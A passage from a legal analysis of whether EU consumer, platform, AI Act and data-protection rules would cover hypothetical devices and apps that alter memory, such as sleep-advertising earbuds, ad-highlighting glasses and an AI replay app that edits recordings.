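Disclosure changes the result more for the glasses than for the earbuds. A wearer who knows about the sponsor and can recognise the paid highlights is much like someone looking at an advertisement, so the directive does not cover that case. The maker would still have to make the paid highlights recognisable. If the glasses also highlight road signs and friends' faces, a wearer who saw one notice before first use may not know, months later, which highlights are paid for.

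The general test arguably covers the disclosed earbuds. Professional diligence depends on what is honest and fair in the trade, and there is no settled practice for advertising to people who are asleep. An authority could point out that UNESCO's member states have agreed to discourage marketing during sleep, and that the EU's Charter protects mental integrity. The company would answer that its customers agreed to the sounds and can take the earbuds out. The authority would also have to argue that a customer who accepts advertising in general cannot consider any particular advertisement while asleep, and so makes a less informed decision the next day. The argument is reasonable, but no court has ruled on anything like it.

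### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online intermediaries, forbids online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Unlike the directive, Article 25 does not require those decisions to be about a product.

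Despite this breadth, Article 25 does not cover most devices that affect memory. It applies only to online platforms, meaning services that store information for their users and spread it to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces. Earbuds that play sounds to one person and glasses that highlight groceries are not online platforms. The article also exempts most small companies.

Article 25 also excludes practices that the directive or the GDPR already covers, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. Those laws cover most manipulation of consumers, so little is left for Article 25 to cover. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), who want stronger rules, conclude that the DSA's scope and enforcement are insufficient to prevent harmful design.

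Only the replay app might fall within what remains of Article 25's scope. If a virtual-reality social network like the one in the "Buy a Friend" scenario were open to the public and altered shared recordings without telling viewers, it would deceive its users, possibly without affecting any purchase. But if continuing to use the network is a transactional decision, as the Commission's guidance suggests, the directive covers the practice, so Article 25 does not.

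### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The proposal, COM(2026) 1100, would turn the directive into a regulation, which would apply directly and replace 27 sets of national rules. It would also add a chapter on digital practices. It would keep the directive's general test, its rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and its annex of banned practices. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, call the proposal's title a misnomer because the regulation would also apply offline, and would prefer "Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation".

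The memorandum mentions risks to consumers' "mental and physical wellbeing" as well as to their economic interests. It also states that the new rules apply only where the conduct qualifies as a commercial practice between a business and a consumer. The rules would therefore cover a change to someone's memory only if it had some connection with a product.

| Article | What it would do | Where it matters for memory |
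|---|---|---|
| 3(3) | Makes continued use of a service a transactional decision | Replay apps and other free services |
| 5(3) | Recognises vulnerability due to a grave misfortune or circumstance | Grieving users |
| 10 | Bans interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate, and adds a blacklist | All three cases, if their software is an online interface |
| 12 | Limits advertising based on profiling | Earbuds that learn from brain signals |
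| 17 | Mostly requires an off switch for addictive features | Apps and chatbots that encourage compulsive use |

**Deceptive interfaces.** Article 10 would forbid any trader to design, organise or operate an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or likely to "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. The rule borrows from Article 25 of the DSA but would apply to every trader with an online interface. Under Article 5(4)(c), a breach of any rule in the new chapter would automatically be unfair, so an authority would not also have to apply the two-part test.

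A blacklist would ban ten deceptive designs outright, including fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and needlessly complicated ways to refuse (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). These examples all involve interface design, and none resembles a sound played during sleep or an altered recording.

The Commission could add to this list by itself, through a delegated act. If sleep advertising appeared on the market, this would be a quicker way to ban it than new legislation. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute about the power, because EU law reserves the essential elements of legislation for the Parliament and the Council. Sibony and colleagues welcome the power and want it to cover the whole blacklist, including offline practices.

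**Targeted advertising.** Article 12 would prohibit advertising based on profiling when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or when the advertising uses special categories of data, such as health data. This would extend rules that already apply to platforms under the DSA. The DSA's ban on using special categories of data has no exception for consent.

A recording of someone's sleep may well be health data, and if the disclosed earbuds used it to determine which sounds worked best on that person, this would probably be profiling. If Article 12 follows the DSA, the customer's agreement would not make this lawful. The authority would have a weaker case if the earbuds merely timed a sound to a slow brain wave, because profiling means evaluating something about a person, and the earbuds might play every customer the same jingle.

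According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 12 leaves out a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, which was part of the option preferred in the Commission's impact assessment.

**Addictive design.** *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) points out that the proposal and the EU KIDS Act, a proposed law on children's safety online, would put the term "addictive design" into the operative provisions of EU legislation for the first time. Article 17 of the proposal covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, endless scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. Companies would mostly have to let people switch these features off.

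Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, thinks this leaves too much to users. The Commission considered having such features off by default, but rejected the idea partly to avoid disrupting business models and the consumer's experience. In its consultation, 58 percent of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to opt in. Domínguez de Olazábal also worries that companies will use the off switch as a defence when a feature is manipulative. An off switch is even less useful against effects on memory, because a user who turns off altered replays keeps any false memories they have already formed.

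**Fines.** Under Article 35(6), the Commission could fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, but only in cases it takes up itself, which must involve widespread breaches across the EU. Its power to investigate these cases comes from a separate enforcement proposal, and Benton (2026), in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*, attributes the fines to that proposal, so the 6 percent depends on both laws passing. In cross-border cases handled by national authorities, the maximum fine would remain at least 4 percent of turnover in the countries concerned. The regulation would apply 12 months after it enters into force.

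### Whether glasses, headsets and voice assistants are online interfaces

Article 10 applies to online interfaces, a term that suggests websites and apps. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) lists the services affected by the proposal as social media and video platforms, online shops, streaming services, booking sites and online gaming. The list includes no wearable devices, but a newspaper's examples do not establish the legal definition.

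EU law already defines "online interface" elsewhere. In the Digital Services Act, it is any software, including websites and applications. The current regulation on cooperation between consumer authorities also defines it as software, but requires that it be operated by or for a trader and give consumers access to the trader's goods or services. Neither definition requires a screen or mentions headsets, glasses or voice.

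If the Digital Fairness Act uses "interface" in the same way, the term would cover software but not the device it runs on. It would include the software that decides what a pair of glasses highlights, a headset's replay app, the software that writes an AI notetaker's meeting summaries, and even a voice assistant, whose users only talk and listen.

It is less certain that the earbuds are an online interface. Their companion app clearly is one, but at night the software in the earbuds may run without an internet connection, and the customer is not using it to reach any goods or services. A company could argue that software is not an *online* interface when it is offline and its user is asleep. Parliament and the Council could prevent this argument by naming wearable devices and sound in the definition. For now, Article 10 probably covers glasses, headsets and voice assistants, but only arguably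 covers sounds played during sleep.

### Is continued use enough in the replay case?

The easiest way to apply the directive to the undisclosed replay app is to look at the product rather than the altered memory, as the FTC would. Someone who pays for a subscription without knowing about the alterations has made an uninformed transactional decision, which the directive covers. If the app is free, the authority has to rely on the user's decision to keep or continue using it, and whether the directive covers that decision depends on whether a court accepts the Commission's guidance.

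Article 3(3) would settle the point. Sibony and colleagues describe it as consolidating an interpretation that has emerged over the years, and approve of making that interpretation easier to find in the text. Domínguez de Olazábal connects it with the way companies now profit from keeping people engaged even when nobody buys anything. The provision would cover the replay app that alters recordings without telling users, whether or not it charged a fee, if the average user would have stopped using it on learning of the alterations. That seems likely for an app that people use to look back at their own lives.

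If the consumer's decision is whether to keep using the app, the law would cover the app but not its effect on memory. The unlawful act would be hiding the alterations. An authority could find a breach even if they had no effect on memory, so it would not matter whether the user now misremembers their father's funeral. The company could comply by disclosing the alterations and continuing to make them.

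The change in memory would matter legally only if it caused the continued use. For example, an app might make old holidays look sunnier, and its users might come to remember them that way and return every evening because they enjoy those memories. An authority could then argue that the altered memories had distorted a transactional decision, but it would need evidence that people came back because of them. Experiments on edited photographs and altered replays have measured what people remember or feel, not how often they return to an app.

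This argument might work even against the version of the app that discloses its alterations. The user initially agreed to them, but after watching a replay many times may no longer know which parts were real. Their later decisions would then be less informed than the first. This is the best available argument against that version, but it fails for a user who watches one altered replay, is left with a false memory and never opens the app again.

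Article 10 could avoid the problem, depending on how courts read the word "otherwise". It bans interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or to "otherwise" distort their economic behaviour. On one reading, deceiving or manipulating people is enough by itself, so an authority would not have to identify any decision about a product. On the other, "otherwise" implies that deception and manipulation are themselves ways of distorting economic behaviour, so an authority would still have to identify such a decision in the replay case. The second reading fits a law about commercial practices better, but the first has some support in Article 25 of the DSA, which supplied the wording and is not limited to economic decisions.

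The new vulnerability test in Article 5(3) would help some users of the disclosed app. People could count as vulnerable because of a "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair their judgment. A recent death in the family fits that description far better than it fits the directive's current wording. A company that marketed altered replays to widows and widowers would then have to expect courts to judge its warnings by their effect on a grieving person.

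| Case | Directive, in force | Digital Fairness Act, if adopted as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Earbuds, undisclosed | Covered | Covered |
| Earbuds, disclosed | Arguably covered | Arguably covered, with a stronger case if they profile the sleeper |
| Glasses, undisclosed | Covered | Covered |
| Glasses, disclosed | Not covered if paid highlights are recognisable | Arguably covered, if highlighting counts as manipulation |
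| Replay, undisclosed | Covered if the user pays, arguably covered if it is free | Covered |
| Replay, disclosed | Not covered, except arguably for vulnerable users | Arguably covered |

The directive's remedies also fit altered memories poorly. Since 2022, it has given consumers harmed by an unfair practice a right to remedies such as compensation, a price reduction or an end to the contract. A refund makes sense for earbuds that turned out to carry advertising, but a user of the free replay app has no price to recover. Whether that user can claim compensation for a false memory depends largely on how each country's law treats non-financial harm.

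### Support for the proposal and objections to it

BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, which represents national consumer groups, supports the proposal. In *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, published the day before the Commission's text, BEUC's director general, Agustín Reyna, describes the act as a way to give people back control over the time and money they spend online. Treating continued use as a transactional decision rests on the same idea, that time counts as well as money. BEUC considers the directive a safety net that needs reworking, and notes that newer laws such as the DSA and the AI Act are limited in scope.

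BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) puts the financial harm from unfair digital practices at €7.9 billion a year at least. The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year, including the value of lost time. Both figures concern familiar online practices and are not evidence about memory, which played no noticeable part in the arguments for the act.

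The technology industry's main objection is that existing law is enough. Apple, Google and TikTok made this argument in the Commission's consultation, according to EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. CCIA's *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026), a statement by a technology trade association, adds that authorities have yet to enforce those rules consistently. Three retailers' associations agree in EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). They cite their own 2024 study, which found the present framework largely adequate for dealing with dark patterns, and ask for better enforcement instead of new rules.

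The industry's argument is reasonable for products that influence memory, because the directive already covers the undisclosed earbuds and glasses. A new law would add little except larger fines and a simpler way to prove violations, though the simpler proof may be worth having. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but partly blames the spread of such design on the complicated assessments regulators must make before they can call a practice unfair. The assessment would be especially complicated for a sleep device. Four German-speaking experts quoted by Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) in *Digitalregeln* likewise see the act as an important update, provided authorities enforce it consistently.

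CCIA's objection to the vulnerability test is stronger. It argues that companies expected to foresee addiction or financial distress might have to monitor their customers for it, which conflicts with the GDPR's principle of collecting as little data as possible. Under Articles 12 and 13 (on personalised advertising and pricing), companies need not process extra data to identify vulnerable people. That assurance covers only those two articles, while the general test in Article 5(3) applies much more widely. A headset maker that tracked heart rate to detect and protect grieving users would be collecting the same information that another company could use to choose which memories to alter.

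CCIA also warns that the ban on repeatedly asking people to reconsider a choice could block useful reminders, such as prompts to turn on stronger login security. Parliament and the Council could prevent this by adding an exception. Any ban on interfaces that affect memory would raise a similar problem, since language apps, calendars and photo albums are all meant to change what their users remember.

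## Subliminal and manipulative techniques under the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation, whether or not the decision they distort concerns a product. The ban therefore seems to avoid the main obstacle to applying consumer law to the replay case, but it applies only if the decision is likely to cause significant harm. Most influences on memory are too slight to meet that condition, or their consequences are too hard to trace.

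### The conditions of Article 5(1)(a)

The ban has applied since February 2, 2025. A company breaks it only if all of these conditions are met:

- It puts an AI system on the market, supplies it for use, or uses it.
- The system deploys a subliminal technique, or a purposefully manipulative or deceptive one.
- The objective or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
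- People therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) require a plausible causal link between the technique and the distorted behaviour, and between that behaviour and the harm. They recommend reading the ban narrowly because it carries the act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

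Under the definition set out in IAPP's *Neurotechnologies under the EU AI Act*, an AI system works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or content. Glasses that recognise a cereal box clearly qualify. The earbuds qualify if a trained model detects the stages of sleep, but perhaps not if they follow a fixed rule that an engineer wrote, such as playing a sound whenever the signal falls below a certain voltage. The AI can also be in a connected app or the cloud. A replay app qualifies if AI alters the recordings, but a person who edits them by hand with ordinary software is not using an AI system.

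The act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. In the "Buy a Friend" scenario, Jim could insert himself into Jenny's party without breaking the ban, but the company that sold him the feature would not be exempt.

### Unseen stimuli and unnoticed effects

The act does not define "subliminal". Cognitive scientists usually use the word for a stimulus that affects people without their knowing they perceived it, such as a picture shown for a few milliseconds. *Recital 29*, the introductory paragraph on manipulation, helps courts interpret the act. It uses the word in a similar sense, describing subliminal components as sounds, images and video that people cannot perceive.

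The guidelines define subliminal techniques more broadly. Under their definition, a technique is subliminal if the person remains unaware of the influence, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions and opinions. The wearer of the glasses sees the cereal box brighten but doesn't notice what the highlight does to their memory, so the highlight is subliminal under the guidelines' definition but not under the recital's description. The glasses case is very close to one of the guidelines' examples, "misdirection", in which a system draws attention to some things to prevent people from noticing others.

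This definition is so wide that much of advertising would count as subliminal, since hardly anyone knows how an ordinary advertisement affects them. The other conditions would then have to separate lawful advertising from unlawful.

A court that preferred the narrow meaning could still find the glasses "purposefully manipulative". The guidelines use this term for techniques that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people's behaviour in a way that undermines their autonomy. Such techniques can be visible or audible, like background music that makes people anxious. No human has to intend the manipulation, because an AI system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data.

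The earbuds meet this condition on any sensible reading, because the article refers to techniques "beyond a person's consciousness" and a sleeper is not conscious of the sounds they play. This is true even though their maker might argue that the sounds are not beyond human perception, since a person could hear them if awake. The guidelines also mention "dream-hacking" among the techniques to which AI could extend.

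*Brain stimulation may be a subliminal technique* (Bublitz, Kellmeyer and Molnár-Gábor, 2025) raises the possibility that the ban also covers direct stimulation by electrical and similar methods. This would matter for a headband that applies a weak current without reading brain activity, a device the Minnesota and Vermont bills would not have covered. The recital introduces its list of sounds, images and video with "such as", so the list is not complete, although a company could object that it does not mention stimulation.

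Recital 29 warns that brain interfaces and virtual reality could make manipulation easier because they give more control over what people see and hear. The guidelines' only worked example of a brain interface is a game with brain-sensing headgear that secretly trains players' brains so that it can infer private information, such as bank details. Most of the harm in this example comes from what the company learns, and the guidelines have no comparable example of a device changing what someone remembers. They also state that the ban does not apply to brain interfaces in general.

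The replay app fits the third kind of technique, deception, which means presenting false or misleading information in a way that deceives people and influences their behaviour. An altered recording that passes for the original deceives people with false information, which meets the first part of this definition. A mistake by an AI notetaker generally doesn't count as deception because the guidelines exclude incidental errors, particularly where the company has warned users and taken precautions.

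### Definitions of manipulation

Scholars disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. In a 2019 article on online manipulation, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein instead calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection.

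If the maker doesn't disclose the highlights, the glasses are manipulative under either definition. Once the maker explains the highlights, they are no longer hidden, so the first definition probably stops applying. Sunstein's definition might still apply, since a bright outline attracts the eye before the wearer thinks. But it might also apply to a large red "Sale" sign, which few people would want to ban.

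The AI Act combines the two approaches. The guidelines describe manipulation as covert in most cases, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban can also apply when people know about a technique but cannot resist it. Someone who agrees to let advertisers play sounds while they sleep fits this description well.

### Do subliminal messages work?

Grady (2022), in *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic*, argues that the ban rests on unfounded fears of mind control and would hold back useful products, and that other laws already protect people. Grady traces the fear to 1957, when the market researcher James Vicary claimed that hidden messages in a cinema had made people buy more popcorn and Coca-Cola, though he later admitted that he had too little data to show this. Bird & Bird's *Neurotechnologies Under The AI Act* also notes that many scientists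 doubt whether subliminal messages change behaviour.

The scepticism is fair for flashed pictures and whispered slogans. It is less convincing for sounds played during sleep, because participants in the nap experiment by Ai and colleagues changed their choices slightly. Grady was also writing about a draft that covered only subliminal techniques and only physical or psychological harm. Legislators later added manipulative and deceptive techniques and financial harm, and raised the threshold to "significant" harm. The final ban depends much less on whether hidden messages work, and it is unlikely to apply to a company whose messages have no effect.

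### The broadcasting ban

European law banned subliminal techniques in television advertising in 1989. The rule is now in Article 9 of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which, as Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory explains, prohibits commercial communications that use subliminal techniques. Unlike the AI Act's ban, this one applies whether or not the techniques distort a decision or cause harm.

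This rule would be far easier to enforce against the earbuds, but it does not apply to them. The directive defines an audiovisual commercial communication as images, with or without sound, that accompany a programme or a user's video. The earbuds produce no images, and the glasses highlight real objects in a shop, so their images do not accompany a programme. An altered replay of a birthday party could appear on a video-sharing service, but it does not advertise anything.

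The difference in strictness makes some sense, because a ban limited to paid advertising can be strict without affecting much else. The AI Act applies to every kind of AI system in almost every setting, including medical treatment and education, so its drafters needed some way to exclude harmless uses. They could have kept a strict rule for advertising and applied the harm test only to other uses. Under these two laws alone, an advertiser may not use a subliminal message in a television commercial but may use one in AI earbuds if it does no significant harm.

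### From a changed memory to a decision

Under the guidelines, a person makes an informed decision when they know the options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. Users of the undisclosed earbuds do not know about that possible effect when they shop. But the impairment must also be appreciable, which excludes minor influences, and people's choices shifted only slightly in the nap experiment.

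The authority can make its case easier in two ways. It can rely on the company's objective instead of the effect, since an advertiser who pays to have sounds played to people while they sleep obviously wants to change what they buy. It can also consider individuals instead of the average person if a system tailors its influence to each user, as earbuds would if they learned which sounds worked best on someone's brain.

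In the replay case, a user who remembers a dull holiday as a happy one has a false belief but may never make a decision based on it. Under the guidelines, distortion can affect how people form opinions and beliefs, which gives an authority some basis for counting the false memory itself as distortion. But the article refers to behaviour, and requires that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. A court that ignored the decision requirement would be rewriting part of a law that the Commission wants read narrowly.

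The decision does not have to come soon after the manipulation. Recital 29 includes harms that build up over time, and under the guidelines a harm can appear at any time as long as it is reasonably likely. Suppose an altered replay leads a woman to remember her brother insulting her, and four years later she leaves him out of her will. The delay alone would not defeat the case, but other events in those four years could, because the guidelines exclude consequences of outside factors that the company could not reasonably have foreseen. The available experiments are of little help because they measured memories within minutes, days or weeks and did not follow what people later did.

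### Significant harm

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The guidelines tell authorities to consider how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts. Long-lasting or irreversible harm typically counts as significant. Harm in the replay case may therefore qualify, since nobody can restore the original memory once the altered one has replaced it. The harm must also result from the distorted behaviour. On that reading, a false memory that saddens someone for years is not enough unless it leads them to do something harmful.

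The same requirement weakens the case against the earbuds. Lost sleep might be the most serious injury they cause, but it comes directly from the sounds rather than from a decision. An authority could reply that customers decide each night to wear the earbuds, and wouldn't if they knew about the advertisers. But that decision results from what the maker failed to tell them, and an incomplete product description is hard to call a technique deployed by an AI system.

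Small losses to many people do not add up to significant harm under the guidelines, which treat the number of people affected as relevant but also require a material and significant effect on each individual. Paying slightly more for crisps cannot meet this test, even if ten million people do it. Under the FTC's unfairness rule, by contrast, a small harm to many people can count as substantial.

The result would be different if the earbuds advertised online betting to people with gambling problems, or expensive loans to people in debt, because the financial harm to each customer could easily be significant. One of the guidelines' examples of a system likely to fall within the ban is a chatbot that uses brief visual cues and inaudible sounds to push people into significantly harmful financial decisions.

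The guidelines are lenient towards hidden influence meant to benefit people. They describe a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards a healthier life and away from smoking, and conclude that it is unlikely to cause significant harm. This leniency is hard to reconcile with the ban's stated purpose of protecting autonomy. A company that secretly strengthened its customers' memories of vegetables while they slept would interfere with their minds just as much as one that did the same for crisps.

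### Persuasion and disclosure

The ban does not apply to lawful persuasion, which the guidelines distinguish from manipulation mainly by its openness. A persuader gives accurate information, explains what the system is for, and leaves people able to evaluate it. Recital 29 adds that ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself manipulative. It also protects lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy with the patient's explicit consent.

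Under the guidelines, a system that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a language is not manipulative if it works transparently and they freely choose to use it. This example closely resembles the vocabulary study by Salfi and colleagues. The disclosed earbuds fit it less well, because the sounds serve advertisers as well as the customer, and the guidelines associate persuasion with benefits to both sides. Even so, both the earbuds and the disclosed glasses would usually fall outside the ban for lack of significant harm.

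A label may not protect the disclosed replay app from the ban. The guidelines treat visible labels on altered content as a way to reduce deception, but according to a footnote, some deceptive content may still distort people's behaviour despite a notice, and the ban might then apply. The experiment on labelled AI-edited photographs supports the footnote's point. An authority would still have to prove a harmful decision.

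### Exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires materially distorted behaviour and significant harm. But the technique does not have to be hidden or deceptive, and the authority does not have to prove that it appreciably impaired anyone's ability to decide. Disclosure is therefore a weaker defence than under Article 5(1)(a).

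This makes it the more useful ban for some replay apps. People with dementia are a protected group, and if a company sold them altered replays that led them to give away savings, the harm could well be significant. The ban also protects children, some of whom formed false memories in the virtual-reality experiment that Bonnail and colleagues cite. The guidelines advise particular caution with such groups because harm that is minor for most adults can be significant for them.

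Recently bereaved people are probably not a protected group. The guidelines exclude loneliness and other troubles that anyone may experience, because these are not social or economic situations. Exploiting such troubles could still violate Article 5(1)(a). The proposed Digital Fairness Act has a broader test of vulnerability that would suit grieving users better.

### The three cases

The table applies Article 5(1)(a) to the undisclosed versions.

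| Case | AI system? | Technique | Decision not otherwise taken | Significant harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earbuds | Probably | Subliminal | Arguable: small changes in purchases | Unlikely | Not covered, unless the advertised product can do serious harm |
| Glasses | Yes | Manipulative, and subliminal under the guidelines | Arguable: little evidence of an effect | Unlikely | Not covered, with the same exception |
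| Replay | Yes, if AI alters the recording | Deceptive | Often none | Possible, but hard to prove | Arguably covered if a harmful decision is likely, otherwise not covered |

Whether the AI Act's prohibitions apply depends on the harm condition for the earbuds and glasses, and usually on the decision requirement for the replay app. The prohibitions do not cover the disclosed versions, except that Article 5(1)(b) arguably covers replay apps aimed at children or people with dementia. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers the undisclosed earbuds and glasses, largely because it has no harm threshold. The guidelines note this difference and describe the AI Act as broader in other ways, since it also protects people outside commercial settings and against non-economic harm.

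### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

No authority seems to have announced a decision against a company under either ban. Enforcement has barely begun, because the rules governing it have applied only since August 2, 2026. Anyone who believes a company has broken the act can complain to a national market surveillance authority without showing that they lost money, but they would have to seek compensation under other laws.

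The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first yearly review of the list of bans, found little experience to learn from. Most of the member states consulted saw no need for changes. Of 547 responses to a public consultation, slightly more than 10 percent proposed new bans. The Commission also reviewed 3,791 reported AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, mostly from media coverage. This method would probably miss influence on memory, because people don't tell journalists about effects they don't notice.

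The report did find one gap, which helps explain the replay case. Software that makes fake nude images of real people causes serious harm, but the Commission concluded that Article 5(1)(a) and (b) did not cover it because it does not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. An app that gives someone a false memory they never act on falls outside the bans for much the same reason.

Legislators closed the gap for intimate images within months. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of July 8, added two bans to the eight already in Article 5 and left the bans on manipulation in place. One of the new bans, which starts on December 2, 2026, forbids companies to supply AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's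 *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*. The other concerns child sexual abuse material. The amendment also gave the Commission's AI Office new enforcement powers, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

The new ban on intimate images depends on the content and on consent, so an authority does not have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed. A similar ban on secretly altering recordings of a person's own life would cover the undisclosed replay app. It would need careful limits, because phone cameras already merge shots and remove bystanders, and few people would want to give written consent each time they take a family photograph.

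### "Governing neuro-AI" and the gaps in EU law

Critics see other gaps of this kind in European law. Colarocco (2026) argues in *Europe's AI Rulebook Leaves the Mind Exposed* that the GDPR, the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act together leave cognitive manipulation and neurotechnology partly uncovered. This is right about a memory that changes without leading to a harmful decision. It is less true of hidden advertising, which a fifth law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, covers. In *Neurotech boom EU must catch up*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations finds it unclear how authorities will apply the rules on manipulation and subliminal messaging to brain data outside clinics. It counts 38 percent of the world's consumer neurotechnology firms in Europe.

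The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the Commission, takes a different approach in *Governing neuro-AI*, its statement of September 8, 2026, published by the Ethics Advice Mechanism. The group acknowledges that others have already identified problems with mental integrity, consumer protection and regulatory gaps. It concentrates instead on what it calls neuro-AI infrastructures: the devices, data, models, cloud services and business practices that companies combine to record, interpret and alter what happens in people's minds. It argues that regulating each person's data separately is too narrow, because the same recordings can train models that companies then use in many other products.

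ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) lists five recommendations. The experts want data protection law to give stronger protection to brain data and to what companies infer from it. They call for responsible development of "brain foundation models", which are large AI models trained on brain recordings. They also want protection against disproportionate control when others use such data in important decisions about people, and more public capacity to govern the technology. Finally, they ask for a "fitness check", a targeted assessment of whether EU law is adequate for neuro-AI.

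The fitness check is the recommendation most relevant to memory. It could examine whether the AI Act's harm threshold makes sense for a device that acts on people every night, when each effect is too small to meet that threshold. The group defines neuro-AI as systems that combine AI with neurotechnology, so the check would include the earbuds. Unless the Commission widened its scope, the check would leave out the glasses and the replay app, which change what people remember without neurotechnology.

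## Whether consent can authorise changes to memory and attention

Most of the laws and proposed rights examined so far stop applying, or become much weaker, once the maker discloses what its product does to memory and the user chooses to use it. Whether they should do so depends on what the user has agreed to. In privacy law, people consent to a company's use of their data. Neither the GDPR nor the American state laws require a company to ask customers whether they agree to remember things differently.

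### What counts as consent

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. ISW Legal's *Conditions for consent* adds that pre-ticked boxes and bundled consent do not count, and that withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing. If a company relies on consent to use health data, the consent must also be explicit.

Consent can count as "informed" with little information. Bird & Bird explains that people must know at least who is processing their data and for what purposes. A company can also process ordinary personal data without consent, for example when it needs the data to perform a contract. The maker of a replay app could argue that it needs the user's recordings to provide the service, and so might never ask for consent.

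The EU is considering changes to the GDPR. The Council of the EU announced the member states' position on October 21 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data. Talks with the Parliament were still to come, so the present rules on consent continue to apply.

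Colorado's requirements are similar to the GDPR's but more detailed. Under the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules*, a company asking for consent must identify itself and explain why it is asking, what it will use the data for and which kinds of data it will use. It must also name anyone who will buy sensitive data and explain how to withdraw consent. These disclosures all concern data, so the earbud maker would have to disclose that it uses brain signals to time advertisers' sounds, but not what those sounds do to memory.

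Two of Colorado's rules would still help the earbud customer, assuming the state's law covers brain recordings that do not identify anyone. The maker would need separate consent for sleep sounds and for advertising, because one purpose does not require the other. If a customer accepted only the sleep sounds, the maker could not refuse to sell them the earbuds or withhold a discount for that reason, although there is an exception for genuine loyalty programmes. But neither rule would apply if the maker timed the advertisers' sounds without brain data, and neither applies to the glasses.

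Doctors need a different kind of consent, in which the patient agrees to a change in themselves. In *Therapeutic Forgetting*, an article on drugs that weaken traumatic memories, Kolber (2006) writes that American law requires healthcare staff to explain the condition, the risks of the treatment and the risks of the alternatives, including doing nothing, before they treat a patient. Sellers of wellness gadgets and entertainment apps have no general duty to obtain such consent.

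### How companies asked for consent in 2024

In 2024, neurotechnology companies' agreements with users were often weak even as consent to the use of data. *Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024), a report for the Neurorights Foundation, examined the privacy policies and user agreements of 30 companies that sold devices to the public.

| Finding | Companies, out of 30 |
|---|---|
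| Appeared to have access to customers' neural data, without meaningful limits | 29 |
| Had a relevant privacy policy that people could read before buying | 22 |
| Mentioned neural data explicitly in their policies | 13 |
| Promised meaningful notice of changes to their data practices | 10 |
| Replied when the researchers contacted them | 11 |
| Stated that they may share personal data with third parties | 20 |
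| Stated that they do not sell data | 4 |
| Let customers withdraw consent, at least in some circumstances | 16 |
| Gave customers a right to delete data | 14 |

Seventeen companies told customers nothing about how they handled neural data. Someone who clicked "agree" on one of these companies' policies can hardly have given informed consent to that handling.

Some of the survey's headline figures are less certain than they seem. Genser and colleagues conclude that 29 companies could share data with third parties, but nine of those had unclear policies on sharing. The survey also covered only what companies had written down, not their intentions.

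The figures date from April 2024, before Colorado's neural data law took effect. In a count reported in 2026, six of 57 companies that collect brain data promised not to sell it, a slightly smaller share than the earlier four out of 30. This suggests that little has changed on at least this point, though the two groups of companies may not be comparable.

### The argument from altered memory

The Colorado General Assembly made consent the main safeguard for neural data, even though it found that collecting such data "always involves involuntary disclosure of information", even if people have consented to a narrow use. The law firm Alston & Bird (2024) reads this finding as suggesting that it is an open question whether anyone can give effective informed consent to neural data processing.

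Those findings are about what a device learns. For a device that changes its user, there is a stronger argument against relying on consent, with four premises:

- The user cannot foresee the effect.
- The user may not notice it.
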